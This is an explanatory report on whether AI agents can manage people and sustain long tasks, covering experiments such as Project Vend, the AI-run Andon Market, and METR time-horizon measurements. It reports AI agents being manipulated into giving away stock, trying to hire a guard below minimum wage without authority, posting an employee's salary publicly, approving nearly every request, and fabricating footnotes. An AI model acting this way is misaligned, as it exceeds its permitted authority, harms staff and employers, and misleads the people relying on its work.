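Assigning tasks is easier to simulate. Masters, Vellanki and colleagues (2025), in *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams*, built a test in which an AI "Manager Agent" runs a project. They describe the state of a project as

s = ⟨G, W, C, X, U⟩

G is a graph of the tasks, with arrows showing which must finish before others can start. W is the set of workers, C their messages, X the documents produced so far, and U the weights the client puts on speed, cost and quality. The manager sees the graph and the messages, but may have to inspect a document to learn what is in it, and may have to guess the client's priorities. Those priorities can change partway through the project, and workers can leave.

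The researchers compared three managers, all based on OpenAI's GPT-5, on 20 projects, such as launching an airline, negotiating a contract and getting a university accredited. They ran each project with five random seeds. The first manager, a baseline, took a randomly chosen type of action at each step. The second reasoned about the project before choosing each action. The third read the plan at the start, assigned every task to the most suitable worker and then stopped managing. Higher scores are better.

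| How the manager worked | Goals achieved | Constraints respected |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.135 | 0.432 |
| One reasoned step at a time | 0.313 | 0.589 |
| Everything assigned at the start | 0.502 | 0.475 |

The manager that assigned every task in bulk and then stopped managing achieved the most. Masters and colleagues attribute this mainly to shorter waits. When the step-by-step manager gave a task to a simulated human, every task that depended on it had to wait until the human finished, and the average project took 46.9 hours. Bulk assignment avoided many of these delays and greatly shortened 16 of the 20 projects. The researchers also ended each run after 100 management actions, which probably hurt the step-by-step manager.

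Waiting can't be the whole explanation, because the step-by-step manager completed about 80% of the tasks in its plans and still achieved under a third of the goals. It had apparently created many tasks that contributed little to the result, as people also do.

On projects full of documents and audits, the manager that assigned everything at once respected fewer constraints than the step-by-step manager (0.419 compared with 0.579), because it skipped the reasoning about what has to come first. At the oven company, it might book the lorry before anyone had tested the oven.

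Stronger models seem to plan more. GPT-5 broke tasks into parts 14 times as often as the older GPT-4.1 and recorded 26 times as many dependencies between them, while GPT-4.1 mostly sent messages and asked for progress reports. Models have improved again since GPT-5, so the scores are a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026. The trade-off between keeping people busy and having them work in the right order will remain, since human managers face it too. The simulated staff were easier to manage than real employees in one respect, because they held no grudges against colleagues.

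### Answering the questions that workers can't

AI could reduce the need for managers without doing any managing, if it helped workers solve more problems themselves. In the economist Luis Garicano's model of why companies have hierarchies (2000), workers solve the problems they know how to solve and pass the rest up to a manager, who knows more but has limited time.

Suppose each worker meets one problem a day and solves a share F of them alone. A manager with n workers then receives n(1 − F) questions a day. If each question takes a fraction h of the manager's day, the manager's time runs out when nh(1 − F) = 1, so one manager can serve

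n = 1 / (h(1 − F))

workers. With h = 0.1 and F = 80%, the manager answers ten questions a day and serves 50 workers. If an AI assistant lets workers solve 90% of their problems alone, the same manager can serve 100, and the company needs half as many managers. The assistant has only answered workers' questions. A company that cuts a layer of management after buying AI has therefore not shown that AI can manage.

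Some evidence suggests that AI raises F. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, an experiment with 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, individuals with AI performed as well as teams without it on product development problems. Research staff working without AI tended to propose technical solutions, and AI helped people think beyond their own department. A worker who can get a passable second opinion from software has less reason to ask a manager.

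*AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) builds a related argument into a larger economic model. If AI agents lower the cost of coordinating people, each manager can supervise more workers and companies need fewer managers, while output rises. The model assumes that agents lower this cost, so its results are not evidence that they do.

The simple formula probably overstates the savings, because AI is likely to remove the easy questions first and leave the manager with the hard ones. If that doubles h to 0.2, one manager serves 50 workers again and the company needs as many managers as before. AI may also create new questions. Allan Schweyer of the Conference Board, a business research group, argues in UNLEASH (2026) that when companies add agents without redesigning the work, the manager usually has to check, correct and combine the output. This is an opinion rather than a measurement,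 but it fits the earlier experiment in which people who handed whole tasks to AI lost time fixing the results.

Managers also do more than answer questions. Suppose each worker takes up another fraction g of the manager's day, for appraisals, quarrels and encouragement. The formula becomes

n = 1 / (h(1 − F) + g)

If g is 0.02, or about ten minutes per worker in an eight-hour day, raising F from 80% to 90% increases n from 25 to about 33. This cuts the number of managers the company needs by a quarter instead of by half. The larger g is, the less it matters how many problems AI solves, and g measures the part of the job that AI has shown the least sign of doing.

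### When an AI manager can reject the work

Managers also decide whether work is good enough. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) tested whether this power helps when both the manager and the workers are AI agents. Teams made up of a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager wrote business reports about gaming laptops, based on product listings and customer reviews. The manager could send work back for revision up to twice in the hierarchical teams, but could only comment in the flat teams. Each kind of team wrote one report on each of 43 laptops, with the same models in the same positions.

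The flat teams did slightly better. A panel of five AI models rated their reports 4.72 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 4.62 for the hierarchical teams' reports. The hierarchical teams also used about 50% more computing, measured in tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

The hierarchical teams' reports got worse during revision. Their first drafts were statistically indistinguishable from the flat teams' reports. After the manager demanded a revision, the typical writer kept 88% of the text and added qualifications, apparently hedging rather than rethinking the report. The final hierarchical reports had 53% more words such as "may" and "could" than the flat ones. When the manager never used its power, the reports were no worse than the flat teams'.

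Agachan and colleagues conclude that a manager should send work back only when it can verify that something is wrong. This seems sensible, but their experiment didn't test it. The laptop specifications were the only part of the reports that anyone could check against a source, and both kinds of team got nearly all of them right, so the manager had little to correct.

The quality gap is also less certain than the change in the text. Two human raters compared the reports for 20 laptops without knowing which team had written them. They preferred the flat team's report in 21 of the 39 choices that weren't ties, which is close to chance. One rater mostly preferred the flat team's reports, and the other mostly preferred the hierarchical team's.

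An AI manager seems to have done better with human workers. Agachan and colleagues cite a working paper by Zohrehvand, Doshi and Gulati, *Generative AI Agents and Coordination at Work* (2026). In its preregistered experiment, an AI manager that coordinated people only by communicating with them improved their team's performance. Zohrehvand also worked on the laptop study. Agachan and colleagues' brief summary doesn't give the size of the improvement, so it supports the claim that AI can help coordinate people but doesn't show how much it helps.

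They suggest that the laptop teams' trouble may arise only when both the manager and the writer are language models, which tend to give way to criticism. That is plausible, but the AI that managed humans also relied on communication alone, whereas the harm in the laptop teams came from the power to demand revisions. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether people would cope better than language models with an AI manager that kept rejecting their reports.

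### Software that already manages people

Narrow software has done part of this job for years. A ride-hailing app assigns trips to drivers, sets fares, collects passengers' ratings and can suspend a driver whose rating falls too low. In some warehouses, software directs staff to the next shelf and measures how quickly they work. Researchers call this algorithmic management. It involves two of the six kinds of work in the table, assigning tasks and judging people, and doesn't need a language model.

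Scientific projects also use AI to manage people who collect and analyse data. Maximilian Koehler and Henry Sauermann of the business school ESMT studied this use. According to Workplace Insight's *AI turns out to be an effective administrator for academics* (2024), they found that AI could replicate human managers and potentially surpass them, and that it could let projects run at a larger scale.

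Algorithmic management works best when a company has already divided the job into short, similar pieces that each produce a number, such as taxi trips, which have a beginning, an end and a rating. The job of the head of testing at the oven company isn't divided this way, and her most useful decision this year might be to refuse to ship an oven.

The software also can't identify why a number is bad. A warehouse worker may be slow because she is showing a newcomer where things are, and the system lowers her rating even though she is training a colleague. Unusual cases go to a human supervisor or a support desk. Other parts of a manager's job disappear, since a ride-hailing company has little interest in preparing its drivers for promotion. Algorithmic management is therefore good evidence that narrow systems can supervise standardised work, but weak evidence that they could do a middle manager's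 job, because the company has first removed much of what makes that job hard.

### Project Vend

In 2025, Anthropic and the AI testing company Andon Labs gave a Claude model a much less standardised job, running a small shop in Anthropic's office, in an experiment called Project Vend. The shop was a fridge with some baskets and a tablet. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, found suppliers and dealt with customers, while people at Andon Labs filled the shelves. Project Vend tests running a small business more than middle management, but both involve planning, handling exceptions and saying no.

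Claudius lost money in the first phase, which lasted about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that Claudius was good at finding suppliers and refused requests for dangerous items. But when a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. It also sold metal cubes at a loss. Staff talked it into many discounts. When one of them pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the employee discount, Claudius announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

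Anthropic nevertheless concluded that AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon", since better tools and instructions could fix many of these failures.

The second phase partly confirmed this. According to Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Vend* (December 2025), newer models and better tools almost eliminated the weeks in which the shop lost money. One of the most effective changes was a procedure that required Claudius to research a new product's price and delivery time before quoting them to a customer, which made its quotes higher and more realistic.

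Giving Claudius a boss helped much less. Anthropic added an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits. It also spent some nights exchanging messages with Claudius about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots. A third agent, which designed merchandise, was more useful, probably because it had a separate job.

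Both agents were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months in advance until an employee told them that a 1958 law forbids such deals. Claudius tried to hire a security guard for less than California's minimum wage, which it had no authority to do.

Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters try the system, and they manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Customers trying to fool the system are a harsher test than most managers face, but a middle manager does deal all day with people who want a bigger budget, a later deadline or an exception to the rules.

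### An AI boss with human staff

Andon Labs then tested an AI agent that manages people. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by Luna, an agent built on Claude models. Luna had $100,000 and instructions to make a profit. It chose the goods, advertised the jobs, interviewed about 20 people and hired staff. Within two weeks it had made mistakes with their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

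The most informative episode concerns an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that the problem lasted months, until Andon Labs prompted the agent to look for existing policies and consider whether the worker was a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissing the worker, and people at the lab reviewed and carried out the decision. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, therefore credits Luna with more than it did. The agent judged the case reasonably once prompted, but it might never have raised the matter on its own.

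Luna, an AI that managed a shop, was lenient about almost everything. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which draws on a New York Times report, counts 27 late arrivals to which Luna replied with some version of "no worries". Luna also approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop, and posted an employee's salary in a public channel. By then the shop had lost $62,000, though four months' rent at $7,500 a month would account for $30,000 of that, and many new shops lose money.

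This leniency now looks like a pattern, since Claudius, Seymour Cash and the models in RedlineBench also agreed too readily to what others wanted. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful makes them act like "a friend who just wants to be nice". The problem persisted with a newer model. In July, when Luna was running on Claude Fable 5, an employee who had warned of a half-hour delay opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna logged "no issue".

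A good manager has to be lenient with the right people, so training a stricter AI manager, which a developer could presumably do, would not be enough. The oven company would lose its best tester if it treated a week of lateness after a funeral the same way as 17 late shifts out of 23.

### Whether people need a human boss

Some of a manager's work might need a person even if a system had every ability in the table, because staff may not confide in software or accept its judgement of them. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), teams performed worse when one member appeared to be an AI, even though a human expert was secretly controlling it. Believing that they were working with a machine may have been enough to hurt their performance, but the paper also attributes the result to the supposed AI's limited response to subtle communication. The experiment also tested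 a teammate rather than a boss.

People also bring ordinary social habits to an AI manager. *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* (2025) describes an experiment in which teams worked on a puzzle and a manager then chose one member for a bonus of 50 pence. The researchers told participants whether their manager was a human or an AI, and gave some managers of both kinds a gender. Participants showed gender bias towards AI managers as well as human ones. A follow-up, *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026), found that a manager's appearance also affects how people judge it. Staff will therefore probably not see an AI manager as a neutral tool. But a 50 pence bonus matters much less than a promotion, and participants never had to work with the manager again.

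There is stronger evidence that people will follow an AI manager's instructions than that they will trust it. Drivers follow an app's directions every day, and human teams did better with the AI manager in Zohrehvand, Doshi and Gulati's experiment. Authority in a company mostly comes from the employer. The oven company's manager can reassign a tester because the company lets him, and it could let software do the same, perhaps gradually. The Team Agent users Qadri and colleagues interviewed wanted the agent to earn its independence step by step, as a newly promoted supervisor does at most companies.

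Trust takes longer to test, and Andon Market is an imperfect test because Luna's staff don't depend on the agent alone. They legally work for Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay, as Fortune (2026) explains, and the lab can overrule Luna. One employee, Kaia Rivera, called Luna probably the most lenient boss she had ever had. She also said that she had to "boss the boss" because it forgot things, and that an AI boss with no humans wouldn't work. Her remark about leniency is weak evidence that people will accept an AI manager, because Luna had approved every request for a day off. The shop hasn't yet shown how staff would feel about an AI boss that regularly refused requests.

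## Long tasks: reliability, memory and learning on the job

Luna, the AI shop manager, could write an attendance policy and apply it when prompted, but it lost track of the policy in between. Attorneys, examiners and managers all do long projects where a forgotten decision or an early mistake can spoil later work, so being able to complete short tasks isn't enough to do these jobs.

### Compounding errors

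Suppose the baker's attorney has an AI agent build a timeline of the oven dispute, which takes 20 steps. The agent gets each step right 99% of the time, nobody checks its work, and one wrong step ruins the timeline. If the errors are independent, the chance of success is 0.99^20, or 82%. For a job with 200 such steps, it is 13%. To succeed 99% of the time on the 200-step job, the agent would have to get each step right 99.995% of the time.

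Checking for errors makes success much more likely. If the agent catches and repairs nine errors in ten, only 0.1% of its steps leave a lasting error, and the 200-step job succeeds 82% of the time. If someone can easily test the finished product, the agent can also start again after a failure. With a 13% chance of success per attempt, it would need seven or eight attempts on average. Programming often allows this kind of testing, because a program's tests give a clear pass or fail.

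Compounding is therefore a poor argument that AI can't do long jobs, but it helps identify what they require. Someone has to notice an error before other steps build on it, and be able to undo it. If the agent gets the date of the baker's phone call wrong in step 3, every later step may be consistent with the wrong date. If a settlement offer contains a mistake, redoing it won't help once the supplier has accepted.

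### METR's time horizon

Counting steps is awkward in practice, because people can divide the same job into 20 steps or 200. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, instead measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. (For some tasks it has to rely on estimates.) It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

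P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the chance is 80%.

A ten-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person about ten hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 50% horizon means that an agent succeeds about half the time across tasks of that length, but its results on any one task are often consistent. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. This consistency lets an employer find out which tasks an agent handles well and give it only those.

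Horizons have grown very quickly. GPT-4, released in March 2023, managed tasks of about 4 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, managed tasks of about 12 hours, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). But METR's margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had few tasks left that could show its limits. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

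METR published an update on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) repeats a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. The working-week figure is third-hand and best treated as a rough estimate.

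### Ord's constant failure rate

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for these curves in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Perhaps an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time, just as a radioactive atom runs the same risk of decaying in every second. The 50% horizon is then the agent's half-life:

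P(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

Setting P to 0.8 gives t = h × log(0.8) / log(0.5), or about 0.32h. An agent's 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of its 50% horizon.

Ord's model overestimates Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon. Claude's 50% horizon on METR's original suite was 289 minutes (rounded to 4 hours and 50 minutes in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, 2026). Ord's model therefore predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but the measured one was 27. Earlier models' 80% horizons were also shorter than predicted. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found them to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, while Ord's model implies about three times.

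Ord has since changed his mind and concluded that the risk of failure declines as a task goes on (quoted in Zhao 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*). If so, an agent that gets through the opening of a lawsuit is fairly likely to get through the rest.

Zhao's paper shows that the curve can't support this conclusion either, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape. For example, half of all tasks might be easy, with a constant 0.1% risk of failure per minute, and half hard, with a constant 5% risk. On one-hour tasks, the agent would succeed 94% of the time on the easy ones and 5% on the hard ones, or 49% overall. On two-hour tasks, the figures would be 89% and almost zero, or 44% overall. Someone who saw only the overall figures would think that nearly all the risk came in the first hour.

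To separate the two explanations, Zhao looked at how often two runs of the same task both succeed. For the five frontier models in METR's first data release, the results are evidence against a constant or declining risk, which suggests that the risk rises at some point during a task. For the newer release, the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times. The method also assumes that a long task behaves like a short one that goes on for longer, which METR's data can't confirm. Zhao allows for another explanation, that human time is only a loose measure of difficulty.

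*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also concludes that the risk accelerates, and reports that agents collapsed within as few as 16 self-directed steps. But its figures are hard to interpret, because it projects 42% success over 8 steps from an average reliability of 61% per step, while 0.61 to the eighth power is only about 2%.

If the risk rises during a task, a law firm should split a long job into short ones and check each before starting the next. If it falls, the firm would do better to focus its checks on the start.

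### Professions that need 99%

A law firm or patent office would want far more than 80% reliability before it stopped checking the AI's work. In Ord's model, the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, which gives Opus 4.5 a 99% horizon of 4 minutes. A curve of the type METR uses, drawn through the measured horizons of 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, gives about 7 seconds. These estimates differ by a factor of nearly 40, so results at 50% and 80% are a poor guide to high reliability.

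METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have grown at similar rates so far.

If that is right, demanding 99% reliability delays automation more than it prevents it. Under Ord's model, an agent that succeeds at 99% of eight-hour tasks would have a 50% horizon of about 550 hours. Starting from a 50% horizon of 40 hours, that is a little under four doublings, or 14 months at 3.6 months each. Under the curve fitted to Opus 4.5, the agent would need a 50% horizon of about 20,700 hours, or around ten years of full-time work. That would take nine doublings, or less than three years. Both estimates assume that the growth continues and that the curve keeps its shape, and neither assumption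 is safe. They also apply only to work that resembles METR's tasks.

### From software tests to real work

The tasks in METR's original suite are self-contained, and a program can score the answers. METR gives three reasons why an AI with an eight-hour horizon could not automate all jobs. Its figures describe what a newcomer could do in eight hours, which is much less than someone who knows the workplace could do. Horizons also vary widely between fields. And most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score.

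*Against the METR graph*, by the critic Nathan Witkin, draws on METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. METR's tasks involve no other agents, seldom require careful use of a limited resource and rarely penalize mistakes. All three differences matter for the roles here. The supplier's attorney reacts to every move the baker's attorney makes, an examiner has a fixed number of hours per application, and a missed court deadline can end a case.

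Software results may still be a fair guide to how fast AI improves at legal work, though they could be a very poor guide to how good it is now. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of task, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen, and found similar exponential growth but from different starting levels.

The November update also tested models' judgement, and they did poorly. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The three roles depend on similar judgements, such as whether an argument will persuade a judge or whether a report is good enough to go to the director.

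Figures from inside AI companies measure tasks closer to ordinary work, though still mostly technical ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely by type of task, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

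In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam calculates that the 80% horizon on such real tasks is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already allows for unclear requests and faulty tools. On METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of about 4 hours at the same success rate. Naam calculates that estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times the real figure for OpenAI and 41 times the real figure for Google.

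Part of this gap comes from how people measure task length. METR's hired programmers don't know the code they are given, and an expert in it might finish up to ten times faster, so the same task counts as shorter inside a company whose programmers know the code. Even a tenfold difference would still leave a three- to fourfold gap. Naam also claims that real-world progress lags far behind the forecasts, but it could still be quite fast, since success on OpenAI's longest tasks nearly tripled in seven months.

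Giving agents more time and money doesn't yet make them match people. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimised heavily. METR estimated that each 1% improvement took about $2,500 of human effort, but called the figure very uncertain. The best agents gained about 1% and 1.5%, and were better value than people only on budgets up to about $3,300. On larger budgets, the agents mostly stopped finding improvements while people continued to find them.

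### One researcher's job

In February 2026, a researcher at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, tried to get AI agents to do three tasks from his own job (*How close is AI to taking my job?*, 2026). He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each task, then estimated when AI would do it well enough for him to use the result.

The hardest task for a person was rebuilding an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, built a working site, but it lacked some features and many of its predictions differed greatly from the real model's. The researcher gave AI a 10% chance of succeeding by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by late 2027.

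Claude Opus 4.5 then wrote an article about a forecasting survey, using data the researcher supplied. Its first draft had no graphs, omitted some of the survey's questions, and explained results with claims the data didn't support. He gave it about forty comments over two rounds, as colleagues would have done for him. The model added graphs and links, but so many small errors remained that he preferred to start again. He put the chance of success at 5% by the end of 2026 and 50% by around the end of 2028.

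The third task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, a tedious job that takes him about two hours. One agent had trouble selecting and copying the text. Another, ChatGPT Atlas, copied the main text but made up the footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers. He again gave a 10% chance of success by the end of the year and even odds by mid-2028.

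The third result shows that human time can be a misleading measure of difficulty. Epoch AI cites METR's finding that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer work, so a five-hour horizon in programming might correspond to as little as three minutes of visual work. A patent examiner who copies drawings between two awkward government systems could find AI much less useful than its programming scores suggest.

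These were one person's attempts, with models that are now old. The forecast for the website also assumed that the 50% horizon would reach about a day by December. If the report of a working week is even roughly right, the horizon reached that length sooner, which makes success on the website more likely than the researcher thought. The longer horizon is weaker evidence about the article, because he had no trend to extrapolate for writing and relied on intuition.

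He didn't expect to lose his job even once AI could do all three tasks. If Claude wrote better podcast questions than he did, for example, the difficult part would become asking good follow-up questions during the recording. He expects a job's bottleneck to keep moving like this for years, often to abilities nobody had listed as part of the job.

### Newman's missing abilities

Steve Newman, a software engineer whose start-up Writely became Google Docs, has tried to list those abilities twice. He wrote Second Thoughts' *I’m a Senior Software Engineer* when GPT-4 was the most advanced model available to the public. He asked it to solve a problem from Writely's early days: how to find the changed part of a document quickly enough in a 2005 browser. With hints, GPT-4 happened upon all three ideas in his solution but never combined them, and it dropped good ideas in later attempts.

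He also described a fault in Google's document search that took his team months to find. The system needed about six times as much computing power as planned. The team had calculated that the average document was accessible to only 1.1 people, but a few hundred files shared with thousands of people caused nearly all the extra work. To find the cause, they had to propose explanations, collect new data for a week or two at a time, and remember which explanations they had ruled out. A test that supplies all the files leaves out much of that work.

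Newman wrote his later list in early 2025, after talking to researchers, economists and founders. Second Thoughts' *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* lists six abilities. The table's last column compares his list with later test results.

| Missing ability | Example of what it involves | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Managing complexity | Writing code that fits a large existing program | Much better, judging by METR's horizons and OpenAI's real tasks |
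| Monitoring one's own work | Noticing that one is stuck or unsure | Uneven; many models still choose an answer when none is right |
| Learning and memory | Picking up a user's preferences | Little direct evidence of improvement |
| Using outside information | Guessing that the answer may be in an old email | Depends on the model; some nearly always look and others seldom do |
| Judgement | Deciding when to push back in a negotiation | Still weak in contract negotiation and in METR's November tests |
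| Creativity and insight | Finding an idea that isn't obvious | Some useful ideas in the training-speed test, many of them unoriginal |

The strongest models' abilities may even have become more uneven. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a November 2026 review of GPT-6.2 Astra, the commentator Zvi describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. This is one critic's opinion, though he reports that most of the feedback he saw was negative. On a long task, an agent that misreads the request may do hours of excellent work on the wrong thing.

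Newman's group broadly agreed that learning and memory would be among the last barriers to be overcome, and that this would take significant changes to how AI systems are built.

### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers for the Dwarkesh Podcast, made the best-known version of this argument in June 2025. He had spent about a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with short podcast tasks, such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and rated their work 5 out of 10. He argued that a new human editor might start no better but would learn over six months what he liked and what his audience watched, while the model would still be at 5.

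Patel compares using a language model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes instructions for the next one. No set of instructions would let a new student play well, because the skill comes from practice and correction. He concludes that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. AI could do many of the tasks, but employers would still hire people because people improve on the job.

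There are three main replies, and each has some evidence behind it.

Long contexts let a model learn within a single session. A model's context is the text it can take into account at once, and GPT-4's held about 25,000 words. Newman compared GPT-4 to someone who is always on their first day at work. Patel accepts that models learn during a session, and found that their suggestions improved after he rewrote a bad paragraph for them. A long enough context might extend one session over months. But in Epoch AI's article, Opus 4.5 had all forty comments in view and still learned only part of what it could have from them, so a longer context would not have made it better at learning from them.

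Written notes can carry lessons from one session to the next, but Patel objects that summaries lose the reasons behind decisions. Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement he had worked out with it because its summary of the session didn't explain why they had made the change. Evidence from 2026 suggests that finding the right note at the right moment is also a problem. Luna didn't consult its own policy, and some models on the revised APEX-Agents test seldom searched the messages for what they needed. Newman had already observed that human memory often brings up a relevant fact unprompted.

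Notes probably work better when a procedure forces the agent to use them, much as requiring Claudius to research prices improved its quotes. Written procedures should therefore help an examiner, whose rules are already in writing, more than a manager, who depends on unwritten signals such as the head of testing's "fine".

Developers can also retrain a model on its experience. A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, replied to Patel that companies might update a model every week, and eventually every day, with data from its work. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that people learn at work in much the same way, by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. In his view, AI is worse than people at judging its own results and at learning from a few examples, but is improving at both.

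The small patent-search agent described earlier shows that retraining can work, but it learned from a stronger model's searches rather than from its own work. It also needed about 3,000 examples, which is a lot for some parts of these jobs. The oven company's manager will never dismiss that many people, and may not find out for a year whether one dismissal was wise.

Greenblatt also doubted that learning was the main obstacle. Agents in mid-2025 couldn't match a programmer given three hours, and he thought they usually failed because they were confused or bad at acting independently. That was a good reply at the time, but it gets weaker as agents improve. If they can now finish a week's programming for someone they have never worked with, a larger share of their remaining failures probably comes from not knowing the workplace.

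Patel gave even odds that AI would learn white-collar work as easily as a person by 2032, while the *AI 2027* author gave even odds by the end of 2028. They agreed about most of the facts, but the *AI 2027* author expected AI to automate AI research first and then quickly solve continuous learning, which Patel saw no obvious way to build into current models.

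## Coordinating a large technical operation

Some work is too big for one worker, however reliable and quick to learn. Suppose the oven company buys the rights to the oven that watches the bread and assigns a hundred people to build it, including specialists in heating, steam, cameras, electronics and software. Somebody has to decide who does what and make sure the finished parts work together. Several writers on AI think that a system able to do this alone would have to be very capable in general. If they are right, forecasters shouldn't expect AI to run large projects long before it can do most desk jobs, including the three in this report.

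### The argument for a high bar

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes writes that current AI is nowhere near able to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. Groups of people have done this without help from a higher intelligence. If people were like current AI, Byrnes suggests, they could do small parts of running a company but would need angels to keep stepping in to assign tasks and hold the project together.

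He uses the example to show that artificial general intelligence (AGI) doesn't exist yet. He also says he believes language models will never run such projects alone, but he doesn't argue for it there.

Parts of this reasoning go back to September 2021, when MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI) hosted a written debate between its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo said that mathematics relies much more on pattern recognition than a chief executive's job does. He added that an executive also has to stay coherent over long periods, which takes long-term memory, motivation and metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking). He was arguing that AI might become superb at mathematics and still lack the abilities needed to run a company.

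Yudkowsky replied that people who don't know what two skills have in common will think them more separate than they are. He pointed out that people design cars even though the human brain has a region for vision but none for designing cars. In a later conversation, he said he would find it quite weird if AIs spent a long time being ambitious enough to run their own corporations without being much good at science.

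Written out in full, the argument has six premises and a conclusion:

1. A large technical operation draws on many fields, and somebody has to plan across all of them.
2. The planner has to judge specialists' work well enough to know whether others can rely on it.
3. Parts that work separately can fail together, so the planner has to foresee how they interact.
4. When a part fails, the planner has to revise the whole plan, often in a way that nobody prepared for.
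5. A system that does this alone has to keep doing it for months or years.
6. The abilities behind this work also serve most other difficult intellectual work.
7. Therefore, a system that can run a large technical operation alone must already be very capable at most intellectual work.

The first four premises describe what Byrnes's angels would be doing. Ngo's list of what an executive needs supports the fifth premise, about lasting for months. Yudkowsky made the claim that the same abilities serve other hard work, and Ngo was arguing against it.

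The camera oven shows why the planner's job is hard. Suppose the steam team moves a vent to save on piping, and the vent still passes all its tests. But steam now drifts across the camera, so the software measures the crust incorrectly and opens the vent at the wrong time. Both teams have met their own standards. The company could heat the lens, move the vent back or replace the camera with a light sensor, but each fix would change somebody else's design, budget and schedule.

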